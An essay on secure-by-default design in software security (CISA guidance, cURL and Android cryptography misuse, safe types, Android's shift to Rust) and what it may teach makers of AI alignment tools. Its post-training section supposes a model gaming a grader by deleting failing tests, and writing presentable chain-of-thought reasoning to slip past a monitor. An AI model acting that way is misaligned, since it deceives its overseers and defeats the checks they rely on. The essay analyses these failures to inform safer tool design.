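# Secure-by-default software design as a model for AI alignment tools

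## What "secure by default" means and what alignment tools are

Secure by default is the principle that a software product should protect its users as delivered, without requiring them to change settings or buy extras. It is part of a wider approach called secure by design, in which the maker takes responsibility for security and builds it into the product from the start. Both principles contrast with the common industry practice of shipping a product in a convenient but vulnerable state and leaving the customer to secure it.

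People who adapt AI models are often in that customer's position. A small team can download a model, train it further with a free library and release it to the public without ever looking at some of the settings that affect whether it behaves as intended. Alignment tools are the libraries, services and test systems that developers use to make a model behave as intended and to check that it does. People working in software security have spent several decades shifting responsibility for security from a tool's users to its makers, and some of what they learned may apply to alignment tools.

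### Design and default

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies, defines a product as secure by design if it is built to reasonably protect against attackers who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. "Secure by default" is a narrower term for products that resist the most common attacks without requiring users to pay extra or take further steps, and that make customers acutely aware of the added risk when they depart from the safe settings.

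OpenBSD, a free operating system, has both properties. Since the summer of 1996, a team of six to twelve developers has audited its source code file by file, fixing any careless bug they find without waiting for proof that an attacker could exploit it. They say they fixed thousands of security issues in about the first year. Users who install the system don't see this work. Separately, OpenBSD ships with every non-essential service off, and administrators turn on the ones they need. The developers say they chose this default so that novices don't have to become security experts overnight. They also say that people who have to find out how to enable a service are more likely to learn about its risks, which is plausible, but they offer no data.

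A product can be secure by design without being secure by default. Suppose a vendor ships the same audited code with a file-sharing service and a web server already running, as OpenBSD's developers complain that other systems do. The audit is still just as valuable, but a user who installs this version and changes nothing is running network services he never asked for, and the next flaw in any of them exposes him.

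The later CISA text treats secure by default as one form of secure by design, so a strict reader would object to that description. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. A flaw in the code needs a patch. The imaginary vendor's customer has a misconfiguration, which is a harmful state caused by how someone set up a working system rather than by a flaw in its code. With multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, a company may do the hard work of building the feature well but miss the easy step of turning it on by default, and instead describe it in a manual.

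### From fail-safe defaults to the 2023 guidance

The idea is much older than the phrase. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They traced this principle to a suggestion that E. Glaser made in 1965.

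Their argument rested on which mistakes people notice. If a programmer forgets a rule on a system that refuses access by default, a legitimate user cannot open his file and complains the same day. On a system that allows access by default, the same mistake lets the wrong person open the file, and nothing looks wrong in normal use. This difference matters a good deal for AI training, where a forgotten safeguard may not stop a run or produce an error message.

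Refusing access is not always safe, however. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that the traditional reading of the principle may no longer be sufficient once software runs cars and planes. If a brake controller ignores a command because it cannot verify the sender, it may kill the driver. Refusal protects people only where doing nothing is harmless, so a designer has to know what could cause harm in a given system before choosing its default. Model training raises the same difficulty, arguably in a worse form, because it has no obvious equivalent of denying access, and setting some value to zero may be either cautious or reckless.

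OpenBSD applied the principle to a whole product instead of a single access decision, and Microsoft made it part of a corporate process. After its Trustworthy Computing directive of January 2002, Microsoft defined four aims for its development groups: secure by design, secure by default, secure in deployment, and communications. The default was listed separately from the design because a design can be imperfect. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* quotes a white paper in which Michael Howard of Microsoft wrote that designers should assume flaws will remain in any real product, and that the default state should therefore limit the harm when attackers find them.

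CISA published its guidance on 13 April 2023 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber authorities from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies directed much of their criticism at "hardening guides", in which makers explain how to secure products they have shipped in a weaker state. According to lawyers writing for Inside Privacy, the agencies wanted makers to turn the contents of these guides into default settings and instead publish "loosening guides", which set out the protections customers may relax and the risks of doing so. Customers who never read the guide would then still be protected.

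In October 2023 the agencies, with new partners from countries including Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore, issued a revised edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. According to Wheeler (2023), in *Secure by Design*, the text grew from 14 pages to 36. The revision explains that hardening guides fail because some are hard to find, others require the customer to write code, and many assume the reader already thinks like an attacker. It also extends the principles to makers of AI systems and models, though it notes that some practices may need modification.

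That extension is limited, because the agencies state in a footnote that by "safety" they mean protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. They were not addressing models that a developer trains badly without any attacker involved. The guidelines on secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA led in November 2023 have the same limit. SecurityWeek quotes their advice that, where settings exist, providers should "implement the most secure option as default", but the concern is again with compromise of the system. These documents don't settle whether the principle also helps with alignment. They are also recommendations, not studies. CISA and its partners ask makers to measure the effect of their defaults in the field, and it would be better to have those measurements before relying heavily on the analogy.

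### Four kinds of protection

"Secure by default" can mean several things. Suppose a programmer has until Friday to finish a clinic's appointment system. Her tools can protect her in four ways.

The simplest mechanism is a protective default value. For example, a developer installs a login component that requires multi-factor authentication for administrators unless someone turns it off. CISA recommends this default. Its appeal is that she gets the benefit without doing anything. But if she copies a colleague's old configuration file that contains a line disabling the check, she may remove the protection without knowing it.

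The second protection, an interface that is hard to misuse, applies to the code she does write. Her system needs a search box for patients' names. If she pastes the user's text into a database command, an attacker can type text that the database will execute as a command, which is known as SQL injection. With a parameterized query, she passes the command and the user's text separately, and the database treats the text only as data. This protects her even if she has never heard of SQL injection. The insecure method usually remains available, so the designer has to make the safe call shorter and more obvious. The Microsoft engineer Rico Mariani called this kind of design a "pit of success".

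Some languages and systems make an error impossible, so avoiding it doesn't depend on the programmer's choices. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the block of memory set aside for it, and attackers have long exploited this. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent it in ordinary code. In the April edition, CISA and its partners judged that several techniques that make memory errors harder to exploit were not enough to count as secure by design. In October they called such techniques helpful in the shorter term for old code, but still preferred languages that eliminate the defect. Even these languages may have an escape hatch, an explicit and visible way to switch off a protection when a developer needs to. In Rust, the programmer does this by writing the word "unsafe".

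Finally, an automatic check can stop the work. The programmer can still make the mistake, but a tool scans her code before release and blocks the release if it finds the error. In an example from the October guidance, a product could disable certain key features until the administrator has set up multi-factor authentication. The agencies also suggest a gentler measure, a repeated alert modelled on a car's seat-belt chime. A busy person can ignore an alert, and the agencies themselves worry about alert fatigue. A check that blocks the release is much harder to ignore, but somebody must have foreseen the error to write the check, and people may remove it if it blocks too much harmless work.

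These protections overlap, and a maker can combine them. The "building blocks" that CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* encourages, for instance, are libraries that make a class of error either impossible or much harder to commit. The protections differ most in what a rushed person must do to lose them: copy one line, take the longer route, write a conspicuous word, or remove a test that is blocking the release. They also differ in effort, since a maker can change a default in an afternoon but needs years to move a large product to another language. The agencies write that every setting burdens the user, and that ideally a setting "should not exist", because the product already has the secure behaviour built in.

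The UK Ministry of Justice's *Secure by Default* reproduces the NCSC's principles, including that security should work without extensive configuration and should never compromise usability. Makers cannot always satisfy both. If a protection interferes with ordinary work, users will look for a way to turn it off, and they may leave it off permanently.

### Post-training, and where a developer can slip

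Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but doesn't respond in a consistent way. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since both occur in its training text. Post-training is all the training after this stage. Developers generally use a post-training library, such as Hugging Face's TRL, which is software that supplies ready-made methods for this training.

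One such method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer who wants an assistant for a phone company might collect several thousand good replies to customers. For each example, the training program compares the model's prediction with the collected reply and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that reply a little more likely. The model learns from everything in the examples, including patterns the developer didn't intend or notice, and the adjustments can also disrupt behaviour that the examples don't cover.

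In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks but does not need to supply example answers. The model makes several attempts at each task, and a grader, which is either a program or another model, scores them. Training then makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. For example, if the task is to repair faulty code and the grader runs a set of tests, an attempt that fixes the fault will pass. An attempt that deletes the failing tests will also pass unless the grader guards against it, and training will reinforce either one. The score only approximates what the developer wants, and any gap between the two matters more as training optimizes the score more strongly.

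One common restraint is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength, from zero, where it has no effect, to very high values, where the model hardly learns.

Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. A model that is about to delete the tests may write that it intends to, and a person or a second model reading this text can catch it. Monitorability is how reliably such a reader can detect what the model is doing. Developers can accidentally reduce monitorability if they let the grader see the chain of thought along with the answer and mark down reasoning that looks bad. The model can then raise its score by writing more presentable reasoning while still deleting the tests.

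A developer in a hurry can make several ordinary mistakes. She may forget to switch on a protection, such as a penalty or a content filter that blocks harmful output. She may set a coefficient badly, since the right value for one model and task may be wrong for the next. She may also forget to keep the chain of thought out of the grader's input, or to retest the model's refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. These mistakes don't necessarily crash the program. The run finishes and the scores may well go up, so these are silent failures in Saltzer and Schroeder's asymmetry.

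How much of the software record applies to alignment tools depends on which of the four protections the toolmaker could supply against each of these slips, how much that protection would hinder people who use the tool properly, and whether the toolmaker knows enough to choose a safe default.

The developer here is careless or rushed, not malicious. Saltzer and Schroeder, by contrast, excluded devices that only prevent accidents from their definition of protection, because a mechanism that a user can deliberately bypass is of little value against an attacker. They were right, and the same is true of safeguards in an open-source training library, where anyone can remove them by deleting the code. Stopping someone who wants to do that requires other means, but a default can still help a developer who would have wanted the safeguard and did not know it was off.

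## Cryptography and web libraries that make the safe call the easy one

Rico Mariani, a performance architect, used the phrase "pit of success" at a Microsoft Research event in October 2003. He was worried about slow programs, not insecure ones. His colleague Brad Abrams recounts in Microsoft's *The Pit of Success* that engineers had sped up the layer of software that runs .NET programs, but the company's own applications hardly benefited. A performance team then spent a few days on one of those applications and sped it up more than all the work on the underlying layer had. Abrams didn't blame the application's developers, because the platform's design had misled them in places. Mariani wanted customers to "simply fall into winning practices", and thought a platform failed to the extent that it made it easy to get into trouble.

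Abrams extended the idea to every API (application programming interface), the set of calls a programmer makes to use someone else's code. He thought an API's design and its manual should both steer developers, for instance by giving the plainest name to the type most of them should use. A reader objected in the comments that every designer already wants the obvious way to be the right one, and that what is obvious to the designer may not be obvious to anyone else. The reader wanted usability research on programming tools, and researchers have since done a good deal of it on security libraries.

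### Certificate checks that did nothing

When an online shop sends a customer's card number to a payment company, the shop's software must verify that it is connected to the right server. The server presents a certificate, and the software should check that a trusted authority backs the certificate and that the name on it matches the payment company's server. Without the second check, an attacker who controls part of the network and has a valid certificate for any website can pose as the payment company and read the card number, even though the connection is encrypted.

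In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested how software other than web browsers handles these checks. They diverted each program's connections to their own server, which presented three certificates the program should have rejected. Two were self-signed, one with the right name and one with a wrong name, and the third was a valid certificate for a different domain. If a program connected anyway, they examined its code to find out why. The software that failed included Amazon's and PayPal's libraries for merchants, Chase's banking app for Android, and most of the payment modules for several open-source shopping carts. The study is better evidence of how these mistakes arise than of how common they are.

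One of the worst cases involved a library with a safe default. cURL, which many programs use to fetch data from servers, had checked certificates by default since version 7.10. Two settings control the checks. VERIFYPEER takes true or false. VERIFYHOST looks similar but takes a number: 2 compares the name on the certificate with the server's name, while 1 only confirms that the certificate contains some name. Amazon's developers evidently wanted to make sure that both checks were on, and they wrote the equivalent of this:

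```php
curl_setopt($handle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($handle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

In the second line, true silently becomes 1, which replaces the safe default with a value that accepts any name. Anyone placed to intercept the connection could then read the payment details. If Amazon's developers had written neither line, the library would have protected them. PayPal's developers made the same mistake in a fix released on 27 April 2012. Their previous version had switched both checks off, and the fix set both to true.

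Georgiev and colleagues called this interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), who maintains cURL, replied on its mailing list that, as far as he understood, the judgement rested on this single option. That seems right, but the option was enough to undo a good default in two large companies' payment software. The library could have exposed the mistake by rejecting the value 1, or made it harmless by treating 1 like 2.

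Java's standard library had a different fault. One of its low-level interfaces skipped the name check whenever a certain field was empty, without giving an error, and the only warning was deep inside a reference guide. Apache HttpClient, a popular library built on that interface, didn't do the check itself in version 3, so programs that relied on it were exposed too. Its developers added the check in version 4, but several years later other widely used packages still shipped with version 3, so their users didn't get the fix.

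A more prominent warning might not have helped much either. The manual page for Python's urllib module had a warning in a bright pink box that it didn't check certificates, but Georgiev and colleagues found that even high-security applications routinely used the module.

### The default in half of the Android apps

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues measured how often Android apps misused cryptography. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's store in mid-2012 and wrote a tool that traced how each app used cryptography. They left out apps that used it only through certain common libraries, and the tool finished analyzing 11,748 of the rest. Of these, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six basic rules for using cryptography.

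The most common violation came mainly from a default. Encryption methods such as AES scramble a small block of data at a time, so a programmer also needs a mode, which is a way of handling longer messages. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts every block separately, and identical blocks come out identical. An eavesdropper can't read them but can see where a message repeats itself. On Android, a developer could name the method and the mode together, or just the method:

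```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");  // names a mode
Cipher.getInstance("AES");                   // silently uses ECB
```

The shorter call, which names only the encryption method, is the worse one because it defaults to ECB. In 5,656 apps, developers used this call and got ECB, while in another 2,000 they chose ECB explicitly. Android's documentation didn't mention that ECB was the default, so developers could discover it only by experimenting, searching the internet or reading the source code.

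A better default would have helped a great deal, since nearly half of the apps relied on the bad one. But without ECB, about 7,300 of the 11,748 apps (62%) would still have broken a rule, because only 3,033 broke the ECB rule alone. For instance, 3,644 apps contained a fixed encryption key in code that anyone could download. Unlike a mode, a key cannot have a safe default value, because a key that everyone shares is not secret. The library would have to generate a new one each time.

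These figures count broken rules, not all of which an attacker can exploit. Not all of the developers were careless, either. The developer of one open-source password manager spent two years improving its encryption. He replaced ECB with a better mode but gave it a fixed starting value. He then switched to random starting values but took them from the ordinary random-number generator instead of the secure one.

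Egele and colleagues wanted Android to change its defaults, though they recognised that this is difficult when existing apps depend on the current ones. They also suggested banning calls that don't name a mode, so that developers would have to look into the modes and choose one, but this works only if they choose well.

### Simple libraries and good documentation

Acar, Backes and colleagues ran an experiment that gives some reason for doubt, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They invited more than 50,000 Python programmers from the code-sharing site GitHub, and 256 completed the study. Each used one of five libraries for short tasks such as creating a key, storing it safely and encrypting a message. The developers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl claimed that their libraries were easy to use. The developers of PyCrypto and M2Crypto made no such claim, and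 their libraries left more decisions to the programmer.

Programmers wrote much safer code with the simple libraries on the basic encryption tasks. Compared with PyCrypto, the most popular of the five, the odds that a working solution was also secure were about 25 times as high with Keyczar, 19 times with cryptography.io and 11 times with PyNaCl. This is probably because programmers have fewer chances to make a mistake when the library picks the algorithm, key size and mode. Experience with Python made no noticeable difference.

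PyCrypto and M2Crypto both let programmers choose the algorithm. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, which is weak, while nobody using M2Crypto chose a weak one. The difference probably came from Google, where the first results for encryption with PyCrypto contained examples using DES and those for M2Crypto used the stronger AES. Nine of the eleven people who chose DES mentioned blog posts or forum answers that contained insecure code. A programmer who has to choose may copy the choice from the first page she finds, which weakens the case for requiring every call to specify a mode.

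Whether the code worked depended more on documentation. Keyczar was the safest library, but the odds of a working solution were about a tenth of those with PyCrypto. Its documentation was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant used ASCII art to spell out "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." People using Keyczar were also more likely to drop out of the study, and they produced 23 working solutions, of which 18 were secure. People who abandon a library get no protection from it, and they may well go back to something like PyCrypto, which was more complicated but better documented, and which participants rated as more usable.

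Good documentation helped developers get their code working more than it helped them make it secure. For example, cryptography.io's manual showed how to turn a password into a key using a salt, a random value that stops attackers from computing the results for common passwords in advance. The example used a random salt without explaining why, and some participants replaced it with a fixed one. Egele and colleagues found a similar problem on Android. Only one of the cryptographic interfaces they studied came with useful security advice, and 1,629 apps still made the mistake that the advice addressed.

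The simple libraries also lacked some needed features. Keyczar and PyNaCl offered no easy way to store a key in encrypted form, so participants had to improvise, and many of their insecure results came from missing features like this one. Certificate checking was even harder. Only 22% of participants given that task produced working code, and none of it was secure. Acar and colleagues concluded that a library should support the tasks that surround encryption, because developers can't be relied on to notice the danger and find a safe solution themselves.

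In 78 of 396 cases, the participants believed their solution was secure when it wasn't, and no library made this significantly less likely.

The experiment compared whole libraries, so it can't fully separate the effect of an interface from that of its manual. The participants were also volunteers, and the task description warned them that powerful interests might confiscate and hack the users' devices, so they knew from the start that security mattered. A developer with an ordinary assignment may not be thinking about security.

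### Developers who had no instruction to be secure

A website should store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A good scheme also adds a random salt to each password and makes the computation slow, so that an attacker who steals the database can't quickly test millions of guesses.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to build the registration feature for a university's social network. Half of the students used Spring, a framework with optional support for secure password storage, and the rest used a framework without it. The researchers told half of the 20 students to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces. All the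 students who were told it was about usability stored the passwords in plain text, including those using Spring, so the option didn't help students who weren't thinking about security.

The researchers then extended the study to 40 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that two of the 20 students without the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who had it. Students may not take an exercise seriously, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) studied freelance developers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. Again, significantly fewer of those without the instruction stored passwords securely. Paying the freelancers €200 instead of €100 had no detectable effect.

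Less direct reminders seem to help less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), the researchers asked some developers to write a specification before storing any passwords, hoping this would make them think about security. Writing one improved their solutions slightly. Across the study, 38% of developers remembered to hash the passwords and 14% remembered to salt them.

In these studies, one sentence asking for secure storage mattered more than money, which suggests that many developers could do better but treat security as something the customer has to request. A library could make the request unnecessary by hashing passwords automatically. The most direct evidence for this approach comes from Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, whom Acar and colleagues cite. They compared two web applications that developers had built to the same specification with different frameworks. Security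 improved when the framework applied protections automatically, but developers readily forgot or neglected protections they had to apply themselves. The comparison covered only two applications, but its result fits what happened with Spring.

### Types that keep untrusted text out

The programmer with the clinic's search box could protect its database with a parameterized query, but she could still make the unsafe call. Web pages have a similar weakness. If a patient enters a script as his name and the clinic's site displays it unchanged, the browser of anyone who views the page may run the script. This is called cross-site scripting. Programmers can prevent it by escaping the text, which means replacing characters that a browser would interpret as code, such as angle brackets, with harmless substitutes. But a large application may insert text into its pages in thousands of places, and an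 attacker needs only one where a programmer forgot to escape it.

Google's engineers dealt with this using what they call safe types. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler refuses to build a program that passes one type of value to a function expecting another. The engineers created a special type for text that is safe to put on a page, and made the functions that write to the page accept nothing else. In simplified Java, it looks like this:

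```java
String name = request.getParameter("name");  // what the user typed
page.write(name);                            // does not compile
page.write(SafeHtml.escape(name));           // compiles
```

User text arrives as an ordinary String, but the write function accepts only SafeHtml. The programmer can't relabel the String, because only a few trusted constructors can create a SafeHtml value. Each constructor escapes the text or otherwise ensures it contains nothing a browser would run. However many functions the text passes through, it must go through one of these constructors before it reaches the page.

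A database library can work the same way. Its query type accepts only commands that the programmer wrote out in the source code. If she pastes a user's text into one, the result is an ordinary String, so the program won't compile.

With safe types, the programmer sees an error within minutes for a mistake that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Security experts also have much less to check, because they can focus on a handful of constructors instead of every line that writes to a page.

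Christoph Kern, a Google security engineer, reports that injection flaws became rare in the applications that adopted this approach. This is a company's account of its own code and has no comparison group, but the mechanism makes it believable. The approach takes a lot of work. Text that is harmless in the body of a page can be dangerous inside a link or a script, so each of these places needs its own type. Developers have to convert old code, and somebody has to block the old functions or people will keep using them. That is easier for a company that controls its own build system than for an open-source project whose maintainers don't know most of its users.

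### Escape hatches

Strict types sometimes get in the way of legitimate work. Suppose the clinic's site displays formatted letters that another system has already checked. If the programmer escapes them, patients will see the formatting codes instead of the formatting. She needs a way to declare that this text is safe. Jeff Atwood, a programmer who popularised Mariani's phrase in the Coding Horror post *Falling Into The Pit of Success*, wrote that a well-designed system should make the wrong things "annoying (but not impossible)".

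cURL had an escape hatch, but it was easy to overlook. A line that sets VERIFYPEER to false looks like any other line of configuration. Georgiev and colleagues found developers who had disabled certificate checks, sometimes by accident after testing, and released the software like that.

Other designers have chosen names that are much harder to miss. React, a popular library for building web pages, calls its unprotected way of inserting HTML `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The low-level part of cryptography.io is called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials, and Rust has "unsafe" blocks. In Google's safe types, the way to bypass the checks is called an "unchecked conversion".

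An alarming name may make the programmer hesitate, but it probably helps her colleagues more. A reviewer will see the word and can ask why it is there, even if he knows little about the rest of the program. A security team can find every use with a text search. When Google's security engineers review an unchecked conversion, they answer the fairly narrow question of whether there is good reason to believe that the text is safe in that place.

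There is little evidence on how well the names themselves work. The best comes from the experiment by Acar and colleagues. Participants could do the basic encryption tasks with cryptography.io's simple "recipes" layer, but they mostly needed the hazmat layer for the harder ones. The odds of a secure solution were about 19 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto on the basic tasks, but only about 1.5 times as high on the harder ones. The researchers suspect that the hazmat layer caused the drop, though they didn't test this separately. If they are right, the warning didn't help people who had no other way to finish the task. An escape hatch that people need for ordinary work also stops being a useful signal, because programmers get used to typing its name and reviewers get used to approving it.

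### AI assistants as users of libraries

Many developers now ask an AI assistant for code instead of searching the web, so whether they use the safe call depends partly on what the assistant suggests. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password experiments to see what difference using an assistant makes.

In the first study, a 2023 laboratory experiment, 21 students were divided into four groups. One group had no special instructions, one had to use an AI assistant, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both. Only eight students produced working code. Four of the five students with both instructions stored hashed passwords, compared with two of the five who only had to use AI and one of the six who only had to store passwords securely. Nobody in the group without special instructions produced working code, so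 its results are little help in judging security. The sample is too small to support much on its own.

In the screen recordings, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a slow hash function designed for passwords, to two of the students who had both instructions. One preferred not to use an external library and the other had trouble adding bcrypt to the project, so both asked for an alternative without one. ChatGPT then gave them SHA-256, which is fast and therefore a poor choice for passwords, and one of the two versions had no salt. The students might well have kept bcrypt if Java had included it as standard.

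Another student asked ChatGPT about validating passwords and adopted every suggestion in its answer except bcrypt. By contrast, a student who had no instruction about security got the maximum score. This student already knew about hashing and salting, and read expert guidance recommending a function called Argon2 before asking Microsoft Copilot for the code.

In 2024 the researchers ran a larger version with 80 freelancers. The instruction to store passwords securely significantly improved the results, and adding an instruction to use AI didn't weaken the effect. People with both instructions also scored higher than people who used no assistant, but this comparison may partly reflect the security instruction. The researchers asked anyone who stored passwords in plain text to revise their submission. In the final submissions, 69 people used a hash function and eight used Base64, an encoding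 that anyone can reverse without a key.

An assistant can also make developers overconfident. Yardim and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 students and professionals worked on security tasks, some with an early OpenAI coding model. Those who used the model wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

The assistants in all of these experiments are now old, and current ones are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to which call a 2026 model would choose. Yardim and colleagues argue that developers' habits change more slowly than their tools. That is plausible for the student who ignored the advice about bcrypt, but less convincing for assistants that write, install and run code with little supervision. Such an assistant can add bcrypt to a project itself, so the inconvenience that stopped the two students may matter less.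 But it may have learned from the same old tutorials that led PyCrypto's users to DES, and a developer who never reads the code won't notice if it repeats their mistakes.

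## Android's move to Rust and the removal of memory errors

A safe library only protects the code that calls it. A programmer can still write a loop that reads the wrong part of memory, and in C or C++ it will usually compile. Google had this problem throughout Android, where memory errors made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019. Around that time, Android's developers began to write more of their new code in languages that prevent these errors, such as Java, Kotlin and later Rust.

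### How Rust catches a memory error

Suppose the clinic's appointment system keeps a list of patients, and its programmer writes this in C++:

```cpp
std::vector<std::string> patients = {"Ana", "Ben"};
std::string& first = patients[0];    // refers to a place in the list
patients.push_back("Cleo");          // may move the whole list
std::cout << first;                  // may read freed memory
```

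The list occupies one continuous block of memory, and `first` is in effect the address of the first name in it. If the block has no room for a third patient, the program copies the list to a larger block and frees the old one, but `first` still holds the old address. The last line might print the right name, print something else or crash, depending on what the program has since stored there. Programmers call this error a use-after-free. An attacker who can influence what goes into the freed memory may be able to take control of the program.

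In Rust, the same program doesn't compile:

```rust
let mut patients = vec![String::from("Ana"), String::from("Ben")];
let first = &patients[0];               // borrows from the list
patients.push(String::from("Cleo"));    // error
println!("{}", first);
```

Every value in Rust has one owner, normally a variable. When the program leaves the part of the code where that variable exists, Rust frees the memory, so the programmer can't forget to free it or free it twice. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. A value can have any number of references that only read it, or one that can change it, but not both at once, and no reference may outlast the owner. Here `first` borrows from the list to read it, while adding Cleo would change the list. The compiler rejects the program because the last line still uses `first`. The programmer can fix it by printing the name before adding Cleo.

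The compiler does this by applying an exact rule to the source code, which requires no information about clinics or attackers. There may be no comparable rule for a model's behaviour.

Some errors depend on data that doesn't exist until the program runs, such as the length of an incoming message. Rust handles these by checking each access to a block of memory at run time and stopping the program if the access is out of range. Google used Rust for this reason when it connected Quick Share, Android's file-sharing feature, to Apple's AirDrop. The phone has to read data from another device, and in an unsafe language a malformed packet could cause the program to write past the end of a block, letting the sender run code on the phone.

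### Android's figures from 2019 to 2025

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives the numbers as 223 in 2019 and a projected 36 in 2024, which Google extrapolated from the 27 it had counted by that September. The number rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

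Memory errors' share of Android's vulnerabilities seems to have fallen partly because other flaws became more common. The published figures imply that the number of other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 115 in 2024. If it had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up about a third of the 2024 total instead of a quarter. The 84% fall in the number of memory errors is therefore better evidence than the fall in their share.

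Vander Stoep also reports that Rust made Android's developers faster. He compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of developers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Developers rolled back (withdrew after a problem) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

If this is right, developers have a reason to use the safe language even when they aren't thinking about security. Keyczar, by contrast, was safe but drove some users away. But nobody assigned the languages at random, and comparing changes of the same size doesn't correct for that. Teams may use Rust mostly for new, self-contained components and C++ for old code that many other parts depend on, where changes are more likely to break something.

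### Why the old code could stay

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and Google attributes the fall in memory errors to the age of that code. People find and fix flaws over time, so older code has fewer of them per line than new code. If flaws last L years on average, roughly e^(−t/L) of them remain after t years. In Android and in Chromium, Google's open-source browser, L is about 2.5 years. About 14% of the original flaws therefore remain after five years, a density 7.4 times lower than in new code. Google also cites a study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues that found longer lifetimes, which give a ratio of 3.4.

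A hypothetical team introduces and finds 100 memory errors a year. It then switches to Rust for all new code and changes old code only to fix bugs. If an error lasts 2.5 years on average before the team finds it, the number found each year drops to about 67 after one year, 45 after two and 14 after five. Google simulated a more realistic case in which the switch takes ten years and the code doubles in size every six years. Memory errors still fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code was growing.

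This explains how the total could fall, but it probably doesn't account for all of the fall. The imaginary team's overnight switch reduces memory errors by 86% in five years. Android's errors fell by 84%, even though its switch was gradual and its developers still added far more C++ than Rust until at least 2022. Google says the real results were better than those of its simulation, and suggests that its work to make the old code safer may be the reason. Without a comparable system that made only one of these two changes, nobody can say how much each contributed.

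The argument also depends on people continuing to look for flaws. Age alone doesn't make code safer, and an abandoned library may keep its flaws indefinitely.

### One flaw in five million lines

Vander Stoep reports that the density of memory vulnerabilities in Android is over 1,000 times lower in Rust than in C and C++. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The ratio between these densities is about 5,000, so the reported "more than 1000x" is cautious.

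A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain. But if flaws occur independently, finding one is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of between five and six. Even that would be about one per million lines, some 900 times lower than in C and C++, so the small sample isn't the main concern.

Differences between the two bodies of code are harder to allow for. Much of the Rust is only a few years old, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws than those in the C and C++. The older code may also do more of the work that attracts attackers, such as handling radio signals. Vander Stoep doesn't separate the densities by the code's age or purpose. Google also chose the policy and counted the flaws itself, and it has an interest in showing that the policy worked.

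However, these differences would have to be enormous to explain the whole effect. Even if researchers had found only a tenth of the memory errors in Android's Rust code, the density would still be 500 times lower. The exact multiple deserves little weight, but Rust very likely greatly reduced the number of memory errors in new code.

### The near miss in CrabbyAVIF

The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading AVIF images. The library could write past the end of a block of memory, which ordinary Rust prevents, because the error was in code marked "unsafe". Unsafe code can do things the compiler can't check, such as using a raw memory address or calling a C function. An operating system needs some unsafe code to communicate with hardware and with older code.

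Android's second layer of defence was Scudo, the component that hands out memory to programs. Scudo surrounds larger blocks with guard pages, areas of memory that no program may touch. When CrabbyAVIF wrote past the end of its block, it hit a guard page and crashed instead of silently overwriting other data. According to Vander Stoep, this made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped Google's engineers find it. The engineers were slowed down because their crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, and they have since fixed the reports.

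Vander Stoep calls the case a near miss because the flaw never reached a public release. He says Google gave it the identifier CVE-2025-48530 to make sure the fix received high priority. However, OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025) lists Android 16 as affected and rates the flaw critical, since an attacker might combine it with other bugs to run code on a phone. SecurityWeek (2025) described it as one of the most severe flaws in that August's Android update and reported that an attacker could exploit it without any action by the user. Vander Stoep doesn't address the discrepancy, which matters because Scudo is Android's default but isn't mandatory, so some manufacturers' phones may lack it.

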